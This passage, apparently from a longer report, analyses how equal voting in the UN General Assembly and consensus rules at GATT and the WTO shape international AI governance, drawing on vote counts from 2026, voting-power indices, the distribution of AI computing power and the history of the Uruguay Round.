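After the panel and the Dialogue finished their first year, Russia proposed a resolution to take stock of their work. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, by far the narrowest result in the table.

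The draft had 13 paragraphs and covered only non-military AI. Russia wanted the Assembly to affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the discussion, and to support technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and efforts to narrow the digital divide. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages during the negotiations, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Other delegations had accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, and giving too much attention to open-source technology.

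These concessions did not satisfy the opponents. The United States said the text still favoured some technologies over others, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Ireland, for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus.

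Chumakov said Western governments were using pretexts. He described the supporters as countries that wanted to build their digital future without "a handful of states and corporations" dictating to them, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), from the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role both in creating AI and in setting its rules.

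Chumakov's account is only partly convincing as a description of a divide between rich and poor countries. The Group of 77 nominally has about 134 members, so even if every yes vote came from the group, about 55 of its members did not support the draft. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the second Global Dialogue. Paraguay voted no. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. The same committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with the United States again opposed. Developing countries could therefore form a large majority for a text they liked, but they did not do so for Russia's draft.

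Of the 136 votes that counted under Article 18, 79 were in favour, a simple majority of 58 per cent. If a two-thirds majority had been required, the draft would have needed 91 votes and fallen twelve short. The same 79 supporters would have been enough if 18 of the opponents had abstained. The supporters made up only 41 per cent of the whole membership.

Reports differ on how many states abstained. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47, while Sputnik and other Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for the vote on trade, so the figure may be a copying error. But 47 would mean that 183 states took part, the same number as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms, whereas 42 would mean only 178 did. The draft passed either way, but if 23 of the abstaining states had voted no, it would have lost by 80 votes to 79.

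The plenary is due to take up the draft in December 2026. A text on development and AI governance is not on the Charter's list of important questions, so a simple majority should suffice. Its opponents could copy the American tactic of 1961 and ask the Assembly to declare AI governance an important question, but that motion would also need a simple majority. If the 79 supporters all voted against it, the 57 opponents would have to win over at least 23 other states, as many as they would need to defeat the draft outright. The motion would help them only if some governments were willing to raise the threshold but reluctant to vote against the text, as some were with Beijing's seat in 1971.

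### Whether both powers have lost together

In these votes, the Assembly never adopted a text that both the United States and China voted against. The autonomous weapons text came closest, with the United States voting against it and China abstaining. China may also have abstained in the vote on nuclear command. It voted with the majority in the other recorded votes, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the American draft and the Chinese draft, each with the other country's support.

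Equal voting has therefore allowed states without frontier AI to outvote one of the two countries that lead in it. They have not yet had to outvote both, but judging by the vote counts, they could. If China had opposed the Russian draft and no other state had changed its vote, the draft would still have passed by 78 votes to 58. On military AI, a Chinese vote against would barely have changed the tally.

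The assumption that no other state would change sides is doubtful. The Group of 77 regularly speaks jointly with China, and many of its members have close economic ties with Beijing. If China objected to a text, the group might rewrite it or drop it before a vote. Roll calls cover only the drafts that reached a vote, so they can't be used to measure how often that happens.

The American votes also suggest that a major power's isolation depends on the issue and the sponsor. One other country joined the United States in voting against the panel's experts in February 2026, and more than fifty joined it in voting against Russia's draft in November. The EU, Canada and Australia had welcomed the panel but opposed Russia's draft about it, so their governments were evidently not voting on whether the UN should deal with AI in general.

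### What the resolutions require

These resolutions are recommendations. They do not legally oblige any government to change how it develops or uses AI, and they place no obligations on AI companies. Even when the Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command, the nuclear powers took on no new legal duty, including those that did not vote against the resolution.

The Assembly's decisions take effect within the UN. The United States could not prevent the panel's appointment, and the 40 experts began their three-year term on the day of the vote. The resolution on military AI obliged UN officials to organize the talks in Geneva and summarize them. A majority can thus create bodies, commission reports and put a subject on the agenda over a major power's objections, but it cannot make that power supply the panel with data, attend the talks or follow the advice.

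Resolutions can also contribute to customary international law, which binds states without a treaty once they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The size of the majority matters here, whereas under Article 18 it makes no difference once a resolution has passed. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that Assembly resolutions can be evidence that states accept a rule as law. But it found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish this, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. By that standard, a text with 57 opponents would be weak evidence that states accept its contents as law.

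The text on military AI is weaker evidence of a custom than its five opposing votes suggest, because the United States cast one of them. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the same court held that the practice behind a new custom must include that of the states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China. The Assembly counts the American vote the same as Burundi's, but a court looking for a custom on AI would probably give it more weight.

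## How much power an equal vote gives, by population, wealth and computing power

If all 193 members of the General Assembly vote yes or no, a simple majority takes 97 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 129. Blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 votes, which leaves at most 128 in favor. The United States and China have two votes between them, so they would need 63 allies to block a two-thirds majority and 95 to block a simple majority.

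These numbers fall when states abstain or stay away. Only 136 states voted yes or no on Russia's AI draft in November 2026. Under a two-thirds rule, 46 opponents could have defeated it, so the United States and China would have needed 44 allies if they had both opposed it. The rule also changes which states are worth lobbying, because each no vote offsets two yes votes. Turning one supporter into an opponent therefore hurts a proposal as much as persuading three supporters to abstain.

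### How little a majority can represent

The table shows how small a share of the world's people, output and AI computing power could in principle control a vote. It ranks the members separately on each measure. The population figures are UN estimates for mid-2023. The output figures are mostly IMF forecasts for 2026, given as shares of the $126.3 trillion world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

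| Members | Votes | Population | Output | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 129 | Enough for two-thirds | 703 million (8.7%) | $4.8 trillion (3.8%) | Almost none |
| Smallest 97 | Enough for a simple majority | 278 million (3.4%) | $1.7 trillion (1.4%) | Almost none |
| Smallest 65 | Enough to block two-thirds | 76 million (0.9%) | $565 billion (0.4%) | Almost none |
| United States and China | 63 short of blocking two-thirds | 1.77 billion (22%) | $54 trillion (43%) | About 82% |

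The 129 least populous members, the largest of which is Chad with 19 million people, have enough votes to pass a two-thirds decision. The other 64 members have about 91 per cent of the world's population, but even if they all voted no, they would be one vote short of blocking it. The 129 members with the smallest economies together produce less than Germany.

Earlier calculations by critics of equal voting gave similar results. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) found that the 65 least populous states had 1 per cent of the world's people, but conceded that the two-thirds rule gives small states a significant voice. The UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* found that the 128 least populous members had 8.4 per cent of the population and 11.2 per cent of world output.

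That output share is about three times the one in the table because some states with few people are rich. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore are among the 129 least populous members but not among the 129 smallest economies. Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the smallest economies but have more than 100 million people each. As a result, the 129 smallest economies have about 18 per cent of the world's people, roughly twice the share of the 129 least populous states, even though they produce little of the world's output.

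These coalitions are also worst cases that nobody expects to form. The 129 least populous members include Switzerland, Cuba, Israel and Somalia, which agree on very little. A more likely majority is the Group of 77, which includes India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil and has well over half the world's population even without China. When that group outvotes the United States, weighting votes by population may well produce the same result.

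### Who has the computing power

Computing power is far more concentrated than people or money. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news story about the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but they are less powerful on average.

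Estimates of China's share of computing power depend on what researchers count. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* measured the performance of large clusters of chips and put the share at 15 per cent in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted by owner and gave Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had by then brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the computing power in China.

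*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a data centre's location does not show who uses it, because companies rent out computing power over the internet. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71 per cent of the world's total, and some of their chips are in other countries.

For the smallest states, the best evidence comes from Oxford researchers' surveys of public clouds, data centres whose capacity anyone can rent. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts countries into three groups: the "Compute North", which hosts chips suited to training advanced models; the "Compute South", whose chips are suited mainly to running finished ones; and the "Compute Desert", which has neither. In the team's 2025 count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries hosted AI chips in public clouds, and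 24 of them had chips for training. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

About 160 UN members therefore had no public cloud for AI, more than the 129 needed for a two-thirds majority. Their true share of computing power is a little above zero, because the survey left out private and government machines and companies have built many data centres since then. But nearly all of the 18 per cent outside the United States and China is probably in Europe, the Gulf and the richer parts of Asia.

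Countries with similar numbers of AI hubs can have very different amounts of computing power. The Oxford survey found 26 hubs in the United States and 22 in China, but Epoch estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing power. In August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg used Epoch's database of notable models and found that the two countries together accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

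### The chance that one vote decides

Shares of population and output describe the members of a coalition, but not how much influence a single vote has. Political scientists often measure that influence with the Banzhaf index, which is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which one member's vote decides the result. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who arrived at it independently in the 1960s.

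In a committee of three members, A, B and C, where two votes win, B and C can vote in four ways. A decides the outcome only when they split, which happens in two of the four cases, so A's Banzhaf power is 50 per cent.

When every member of the General Assembly votes, a state decides a simple-majority vote only if the other 192 split evenly. If every combination of votes is equally likely, the chance of that is C(192, 96) / 2^192, where C(192, 96) is the number of ways to choose 96 states out of 192 and 2^192 is the number of ways 192 states can vote. This is about 5.8 per cent, or one vote in 17, and it is the same for every member. Two states that always voted together would decide about 11.5 per cent of the possible splits, whether they were the United States and China or Nauru and Tuvalu.

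Under a two-thirds rule, a state's vote decides the outcome only when exactly 128 of the other 192 states vote yes. The chance of this is C(192, 128) / 2^192, or about one in 860,000.

This drop is partly an artefact of the method, which gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each state tossed a coin. If 193 states toss coins, 129 or more of them will vote yes fewer than twice in a million attempts, so almost nothing passes and a single vote almost never matters. Among only the combinations in which a proposal does pass, a given state could have stopped about 35 per cent by voting no, compared with under 6 per cent when a simple majority is enough. A higher threshold makes a state weaker at getting proposals adopted and stronger at stopping them. This is why the United States wanted a two-thirds rule for China's seat in 1961.

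A common variant of the index expresses each member's deciding votes as a share of the total, so the shares add up to 100 per cent. This is useful for comparing members with unequal votes, as at the IMF, but in an equal assembly every member has the same share whatever the threshold. For each UN member, that share is 1/193, or about half a per cent.

### A bloc of 134

Banzhaf's measure assumes that each state votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, but real governments coordinate. If 134 members, the nominal size of the Group of 77, always voted together, they would have 37 votes more than a simple majority needs and five more than two-thirds. The other 59 members could neither pass nor block anything, so any state outside the bloc, whether the United States or San Marino, would have zero power at both thresholds.

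A state inside the bloc gains only slightly more power. If the 134 members settled their common position by simple majority, each would decide the outcome in about 6.9 per cent of the possible splits, against 5.8 per cent in an Assembly without blocs. The bloc takes all the power from the outsiders but divides it among many members. If it settled its position by consensus, any member could prevent it from having one.

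The bloc could also easily lose its control of two-thirds decisions. If six of its members joined the 59 countries outside it, the opponents would have the 65 votes they need to block. For the bloc to lose a simple majority, 38 members would have to change sides. The threshold could therefore matter more to the United States than the number of its close friends, because under a two-thirds rule it might need to win over only a few developing countries. In practice the group does not always vote together, and it split over the Russian draft that passed by 79 votes to 57.

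### A citizen of Tuvalu and a citizen of India

Penrose applied the same reasoning to the citizens who choose each government. In a country with N voters, the chance that one citizen's vote decides a national majority vote is roughly the square root of 2/(πN). This chance falls with the square root of the population, so a citizen of a country with 100 times as many people has a tenth of the chance.

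Tuvalu has about 9,800 people and India about 1.44 billion. If everyone voted, one Tuvaluan would have about a 1 in 124 chance of deciding a national vote, and one Indian about a 1 in 47,500 chance. Each country's vote then has a 5.8 per cent chance of deciding the result in the Assembly. Multiplying the two chances gives the Tuvaluan a 1 in 2,200 chance of deciding the Assembly's result and the Indian a 1 in 830,000 chance.

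So a citizen of Tuvalu has about 383 times the influence of a citizen of India. Dividing votes by population would put the gap at 146,500 to one. The smaller gap is still very large, but dividing by population overstates the advantage of small countries, because a vote in a small country's election is more likely to decide the result, but that country has no more votes than any other.

Penrose proposed making a country's votes proportional to the square root of its population, so that all citizens would have equal influence. Among the UN's 193 members, this would give India and China about 4.6 per cent of the votes each and the United States 2.3 per cent. The United States and China would together have just under 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent now and 22 per cent if votes were proportional to population. That is still far less than the third of the votes needed to block a two-thirds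 majority.

The square-root rule assumes that citizens make up their minds independently of one another, which is doubtful. People in one country share schools, news and an economy, so their opinions tend to move together, and national votes in large countries are close less often than the formula predicts. Under more realistic assumptions, fair weights are closer to proportional to population. The calculation also assumes that citizens choose their governments in competitive elections. Chinese citizens do not, so the model gives no realistic estimate of their influence.

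### How states actually vote

The Assembly's votes on AI are very different from random voting. If 193 states voted at random, there would be between about 83 and 110 yes votes roughly 95 per cent of the time. The 2025 texts on military AI and autonomous weapons each received more than 160, and the closest AI vote, on Russia's draft, had a margin of 22. No single state could have changed the result of any recorded vote on AI by switching sides, although the index implies a chance of about one in 17 each time.

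The index therefore measures the power that the rules alone give a state, without accounting for what governments want. Estimating a state's power in practice requires knowing which states tend to vote together, and the standard source for this is General Assembly roll calls.

Researchers used to compare two states by the share of votes on which they agreed, but that share changes with the agenda. Suppose the Assembly holds ten votes a year, and the United States stands nearly alone on one subject. If that subject comes up in two votes one year and six the next, a country that agrees with the United States on everything else would go from agreeing on 80 per cent of votes to 40 per cent, even though neither government had changed its position.

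Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, developed a method that separates changes in governments' positions from changes in the agenda. They estimated each state's "ideal point" for each year from 1946 to 2012, which is its position on a single line reflecting how states stand towards the US-led liberal international order.

The model treats yes, abstain and no as three steps on a scale. Each resolution has its own cut-points, the positions on the line at which a government is likely to move from yes to abstention and from abstention to no. A resolution that divides the membership reveals more about most states than one that nearly everyone supports. Each state's position in one year also informs the estimate for the next, so a few unusual votes do not change the estimate drastically. The Assembly often votes on nearly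 identical texts year after year, and the researchers hold the cut-points of those texts constant so that they can compare different years. If a state changes its vote on the same text, the model attributes the change to the state. A state's position does not change merely because the Assembly votes on that subject more often.

The estimates place the United States near one end of the line, with Israel and a few close allies nearest to it. Most developing countries cluster on the other side of the centre, and China is much closer to them than the United States is. This fits the Assembly's record on AI. It also suggests that the two leading powers would face different risks in an AI body with equal votes, because the United States would often begin far from the likely majority, while China would begin near it and could often get an acceptable text without blocking anything.

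This may not carry over to AI. Ideal points summarize votes on what the Assembly argues about most, including Palestine, nuclear weapons, colonialism and human rights. They are also based only on recorded votes, so they leave out texts that passed by consensus, such as the American and Chinese AI resolutions of 2024, and probably exaggerate how far apart states are.

A single line can also misplace governments that vote the same way for different reasons, as Russia and the United States did on military AI in 2025. If the two are at opposite ends of the line, no cut-point can put both on the no side and the states between them on the yes side. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) extended the method to test for a second dimension.

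Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, object that ideal points and older similarity scores discount patterns that involve more than two states. Two governments may seldom agree with each other but still belong to the same camp because both regularly vote with the same third countries. A state trying to build a coalition with 63 allies would want to know which governments bring others with them, and ideal points, which place each state on a line, do not show this.

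In the vote on the UN's scientific panel, 72 members were absent. Some governments stay away from votes deliberately, to avoid offending either side, while others lack the staff to cover every meeting. Members that fall two years behind on their dues can lose their vote, and many of those that have lost it were among the weakest states. Researchers commonly leave absences out of their data, which makes small states' preferences look better documented than they are.

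### Interests and the ability to comply

Even a perfect forecast of who votes with whom would not show how much each government cares about the result. Suppose the Assembly voted on a limit to the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. The limit would affect some of the United States' largest companies and its military position, while most members without data centres would lose nothing directly by voting yes. A yes-or-no vote counts the same however much a member has at stake, so an index built on such votes cannot measure this difference either.

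A state that owns few chips can still have a large stake in rules on AI. Better AI models could shrink the Philippines' large call-centre industry, and a country with weak defences against cyberattacks has a strong interest in who may use those models. An accident with a very capable model could harm people in every country. States without frontier AI may care intensely about a rule on frontier models while having almost no control over whether anyone obeys it.

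Whether a majority can carry out its decision depends on where the chips are. If the United States and China both refused to apply the limit and every other state complied, the rule would cover about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If only the 129 states with the least computing power applied it, the rule would cover almost none, even though those states would have a two-thirds majority in the Assembly.

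States that host data centres are in a stronger position, because they can enforce rules on their own territory, including against foreign companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied where AI chips are located because governments have begun to see control over computing power as a way to regulate AI. By their 2025 count, 24 countries host chips for training and could regulate AI in this way. If the 22 countries other than the United States and China acted together, they could deny companies places to build data centres abroad, but American and Chinese companies could still train their models at home. In the Assembly, 22 states are 43 votes short of blocking a two-thirds majority.

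## Deciding without a vote: how consensus favours powerful states

A state's chance of casting the deciding vote matters only if someone calls a vote. Most international organizations seldom vote, even where their rules allow it. Their members prefer consensus, and WAICO's members have also agreed to seek it before voting. Consensus formally gives every government a veto, but powerful states still get more out of it, partly because they do most of the drafting and partly because they can more easily bear the consequences of refusing.

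### How a text passes by consensus

A few delegations or the organization's staff usually write a first draft and try it out on likely supporters. The chair then holds informal consultations, where delegations put square brackets around the wording they dispute. If brackets remain near the deadline, the chair may issue a "chair's text", a compromise that delegations can accept or reject but have little time to rewrite. At the formal meeting, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and if no one does, the text passes.

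Much of the outcome is settled before the chair asks that question. The states that write the first draft choose its subject and terms, and everyone else has to argue for changes. A large delegation can send a specialist to each of several meetings on the same afternoon, while a small one has to choose which to attend. At the WTO, only a member present at the meeting can block a decision, so a member whose delegate is in another room has in effect agreed to it.

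A government that can do without the agreement also has a stronger bargaining position, because it can let the talks fail. Objecting alone is risky for a weak state, because it has to defend its objection to every government that wanted the text, including those that buy its exports or give it aid.

### The WTO's unused voting rule

In 1995 the WTO took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 trade treaty. Under *Article IX Decision-Making*, the voting clause of the WTO's founding agreement, members continue GATT's practice of consensus, but where they cannot agree, "the matter at issue shall be decided by voting". Each member has one vote, except the European Union, which has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO, currently 27. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. The WTO has 166 members, so the EU would have 16 per cent of the votes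 and the United States 0.6 per cent.

WTO members have hardly ever used this rule. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) finds very few votes in thirty years and gives the August 1995 decision to admit Ecuador as an example.

GATT also gave each member one vote, and its members also stopped using it. The best-known account of why is *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* by the American law professor Richard Steinberg (2002). Steinberg writes that GATT's chairs were already taking the sense of the meeting instead of a vote by 1953, and that from 1959 members made virtually all their decisions by consensus, apart from admissions and waivers. The usual explanation is that developing countries began joining in large numbers in the late 1950s and could soon have outvoted the industrial countries. American officials considered weighted votes but gave up the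 idea because they doubted that anyone could agree on a formula and feared losing developing countries to the Soviet side in the Cold War. Some also thought that the United States had enough influence without extra votes. Consensus protected the industrial countries from being outvoted, and they did not have to ask the other members to vote for their own lower rank, as the great powers had asked other states to do at San Francisco.

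### Two kinds of bargaining

Steinberg had worked as a lawyer for the US Trade Representative, the American government's trade negotiator. GATT and the WTO make binding law, which any member can block under consensus, and he wanted to explain how the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, had still dominated the results for decades. He interviewed American, European and secretariat officials, and he had internal memoranda that the Trade Representative's lawyers wrote in 1989 and 1990 about how to end the round of trade talks then under way.

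He distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, states take the right to block seriously, so they look for a package that leaves no state worse off and spreads the gains fairly evenly. GATT's members started the Kennedy Round of tariff talks this way. Committees on tariffs, agriculture and trade preferences for poor countries had made no progress for a year. In late 1962 the United States accepted that a successful round would have to cover all three subjects, and ministers launched the talks the following May.

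In power-based bargaining, states use advantages that the rules do not give them. The resulting package can favour powerful states and may leave some members worse off than before, even though none of them objects. Steinberg calls this "invisible weighting" because members have equal rights in the meeting but very unequal influence on the result.

In trade, a state's main advantage is the size of its market. Suppose two countries open their markets to a further $1 billion of each other's exports. That is worth 5 per cent of output to an economy of $20 billion, but 0.01 per cent to one of $10 trillion. Relative to its size, the small country gains more from the deal and loses more if the large one withdraws. In 1994 the United States and the EC took about 40 per cent of the world's goods imports.

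Steinberg found that trade rounds tended to start with law-based bargaining and end with power-based bargaining. To launch a round, members wrote a vague mandate that included almost everyone's requests. Drafting then moved to smaller groups, where texts typically began in Washington or Brussels, went to other rich countries, and then reached the "Green Room", a meeting of twenty to thirty-five delegations with senior WTO staff. The full membership usually accepted the Green Room's draft with few or no changes. Proposals from weaker countries often got into the mandate but got no further than committee.

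### Leaving GATT to close the Uruguay Round

The United States did not always use its full power. Near the end of the Tokyo Round, in 1978, developing countries argued that new codes on subsidies and dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) needed a consensus, and that all GATT members should get the benefits even if they did not sign. Some American negotiators wanted to threaten a separate agreement among rich countries, but the State Department stopped them because it did not want to alienate developing countries during the Cold War. The developing countries got their way, and by 1990 only thirteen of more than seventy-five had accepted the subsidies code.

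In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, most developing countries said they would not sign the planned agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. American negotiators were determined not to give them another free ride. In 1990 they devised a plan that some of them privately called "the power play". The State Department supported it because the Cold War was over, and the EC agreed to back it after seeing it in October.

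The plan required a new trade agreement, GATT 1994, which was almost the same as the old one but legally separate. The negotiators packaged it with the agreements that developing countries had refused, and a state had to accept the whole package to join the WTO. The United States and the EC would then join the WTO and withdraw from the old GATT, ending their promise under that treaty to give every member the same tariffs as their most favoured trading partner. Any country that rejected the package would therefore lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

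GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, put the plan into the secretariat's draft of December 1991, and it stayed in every later draft. Developing countries each formally consented by signing, but their alternative was a treaty that the two biggest markets were about to leave.

This is strong evidence that consensus did not protect weak states in the most important negotiation of the period, but weaker evidence that the consensus rule was to blame, because the same threat to leave would have worked against a majority. Steinberg argues that powerful states prefer consensus for two other reasons. Governments can more easily defend a unanimous result at home, and consensus gives them information. Since any member might block, American and European negotiators have to learn what each one will tolerate, and weaker states have a reason to tell them, so the package takes some account of weaker states'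 interests. Negotiators also use proposals to test for objections, since a delegation that stays silent may find it hard to object later. One official described the aim as "filling the boat to the brim, but not overloading it".

The officials Steinberg names as sources on the Uruguay Round worked for Washington, Brussels or the secretariat, so his account of why developing countries signed comes largely from the people who put pressure on them. *Power Politics in the WTO* (Kwa 2003), from the campaign group Focus on the Global South, collects developing-country negotiators' accounts of the WTO's 2001 conference at Doha. Steinberg also judges the results by what developing countries had said they wanted, and he accepts that they may have gained from freer trade overall.

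The United States and China could try something similar in AI by making access to their models or chips conditional on accepting a package of rules. But the power play worked because the two largest markets acted together. If only one of the two countries made this threat, other states could turn to its rival.

### Who can keep up a veto

Many weaker states nevertheless see consensus as their best protection. Van den Bossche recounts that in a WTO debate in May 2024, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states called consensus "non-negotiable". They said it shielded "especially the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable Members" from power politics.

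The following round gave them some support. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, describes how developing countries blocked a range of American and European proposals in the Doha Round, which began in 2001. In earlier talks, rich countries could break up a coalition by offering one member a better deal on the issue at hand. In the Doha Round, developing countries took common positions on many issues at once, so each member had something to lose by leaving. Steinberg also argues that the United States and the European Union can no longer repeat the power play, because they have since signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements whose guarantees of market access would survive a withdrawal from the WTO.

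In the best-documented recent case of blocking, 126 WTO members, 90 of them developing countries, asked at the Abu Dhabi conference in February 2024 to add to the WTO's treaties an agreement on making investment easier. The agreement would have bound only the states that joined it. India refused, because it objects to negotiations that not all members have approved and wants the WTO to settle older issues from the Doha Round first. South Africa and Türkiye later joined India, and the request failed again at six meetings over the following year. The supporters were just over three-quarters of the membership, but they could not force a vote, because the WTO's founding agreement allows such additions "exclusively by consensus".

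The case shows that developing countries can use the veto, but India, South Africa and Türkiye are not small states, and most of the governments they blocked were from developing countries too. It is hard to imagine a member as small as Tonga, a Pacific state of roughly 100,000 people, holding out against 126 others for a year. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues more generally that consensus does not make members equal, because they differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

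The United States has shown how long a powerful member can block a decision. In April 2025 Colombia, on behalf of 130 members, proposed for the 86th time that the WTO start appointing judges to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had every time before. Some lawyers argue that the members could appoint the judges by majority vote, but the members have not tried. The United States has even prevented a meeting by refusing to approve an agenda that included Venezuela's complaint about American trade restrictions, so Venezuela could not get a hearing.

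Today mainly rich members want to loosen the consensus rule. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu 2026) lists proposals from the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Australia, and finds India and the African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries defending the existing text. Goldstein and Sykes say reliance on consensus helped cause the American frustration that led to what they call an informal exit from the WTO. So consensus probably serves powerful states less well than it did in 1994. Still, their proposals stop short of majority rule. Most would make objections harder to sustain or let groups of members make agreements among themselves. Australia comes closest, by arguing that the WTO agreement already permits voting. Every member must accept any amendment to the consensus clause, so a single member can block one.

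### More votes in the General Assembly

Members of the UN General Assembly have the right to demand a vote, but before 2025 they adopted roughly seven in ten resolutions without one. Since then the United States has demanded votes far more often. It opposed 90 per cent of the resolutions that the Assembly passed by vote in 2025, according to a Japanese report cited in News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026).

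The change is clearest in the Second Committee. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the committee voted on nine of twelve drafts on 24 November 2026, and that the United States cast the only vote against five of them. At the meeting that approved Russia's AI draft, twelve of the thirteen texts went to a vote, according to EconoTimes. Over the two meetings, the committee approved only four of 25 texts by consensus. The United Kingdom had complained that the vote on the AI draft showed a lack of consensus, but this objection is weak because the committee voted on most of its texts, including one on sand and dust storms.

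Delegations still negotiate many of these texts as if they expected consensus. In the Second Committee, a vice-chair usually submits a draft once informal talks have produced a compromise. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) includes three such drafts, on digital technology, consumer safety and commodities, that went to a vote anyway. Each received more than 170 votes in favour and two against. Even ceremonial texts now go to a vote. In March 2026, the Assembly approved International Coffee Day by 150 votes to 1, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026).

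The Second Committee is probably an extreme case, because the United States objects to much of the standard language on development. Members still settle many administrative questions without a vote, including most budget matters, on which they decided in 1986 to seek the broadest possible agreement.

### What a major power loses in a count

Under consensus, a draft passes only if no state objects, so its sponsors change the text to avoid objections. If they expect the United States to vote no whatever they write, they have little reason to make concessions to it. Proposing amendments from the floor is a poor substitute for winning concessions in negotiations. In November 2025 the EU tried to amend two drafts by the Group of 77 and China, on trade and on debt. The United States and almost all other rich countries supported both amendments, but the committee rejected them by 103 votes to 54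 and 115 to 52.

A major power also loses the ability to block a text on its own. In 2025, American objections held up a UN declaration on noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, put it forward as a resolution, and members adopted it over the objections, as Devex's *Countries adopt political declaration on diseases despite US pushback* reports.

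Two major powers can also lose when they vote together. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted a Ukrainian resolution on the Chornobyl nuclear disaster by 97 votes to 8, according to the United Nations, with the United States, China and Russia voting against it. The Assembly has not yet adopted an AI text when both the United States and China voted against it.

The United States evidently thinks losing these votes is worthwhile. A recorded vote against a text makes it harder for others to claim later that the United States accepted it, and since most resolutions are recommendations, losing by 181 votes to 1 creates no new obligation. In a body that made binding rules, a state so outnumbered would need allies. The Group of 77's trade draft of November 2025 passed by 124 votes to 2, with 47 abstentions. Even if the United States had persuaded all 47 abstaining states to vote no, it would have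 lost by 124 to 49.

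## Aid, threats and vote buying

A major power that expects to lose a vote can try to change the text or how other members vote. Equal voting makes small states attractive targets, because their votes count as much as a large state's but usually cost far less to win. Ten million dollars is a tenth of the annual budget of a government that spends $100 million, but only 0.001 per cent of the budget of one that spends $1 trillion. In 2008 Iran reportedly paid Solomon Islands, a Pacific state, $200,000 for future votes against Israel in the General Assembly. If votes were weighted by population or economic output, Iran would have gained almost nothing.

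Such deals are generally legal. *International Vote Buying* (2013), a law review article, points out that the same conduct would be bribery or fraud in a national election but is fairly routine between states. The practice has some merit, since payment lets a state that would lose heavily from a decision compensate states that it would hardly affect. But only rich states can afford to do this often, and the money goes to the government that sells its vote, not to the people the decision harms.

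### Payment, punishment and friendship

A donor can pay a government to change its vote. It can also threaten to cut aid or trade, or cut them after a vote it dislikes. But donors also help friendly governments that would have voted with them anyway, which makes the effect of payments and threats very hard to measure.

Suppose a donor gives aid to ten friendly countries, which vote with it 80 per cent of the time, and nothing to ten others, which do so 30 per cent of the time. Aid and votes match perfectly, although the donor may not have changed a single vote. Changes over time can mislead in the same way, because a new government may move closer to the donor and, as a result, both vote with it more often and receive more aid. Successful threats are even harder to detect. If a government gives in, the donor has no reason to cut its aid, so the aid figures do not change.

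### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

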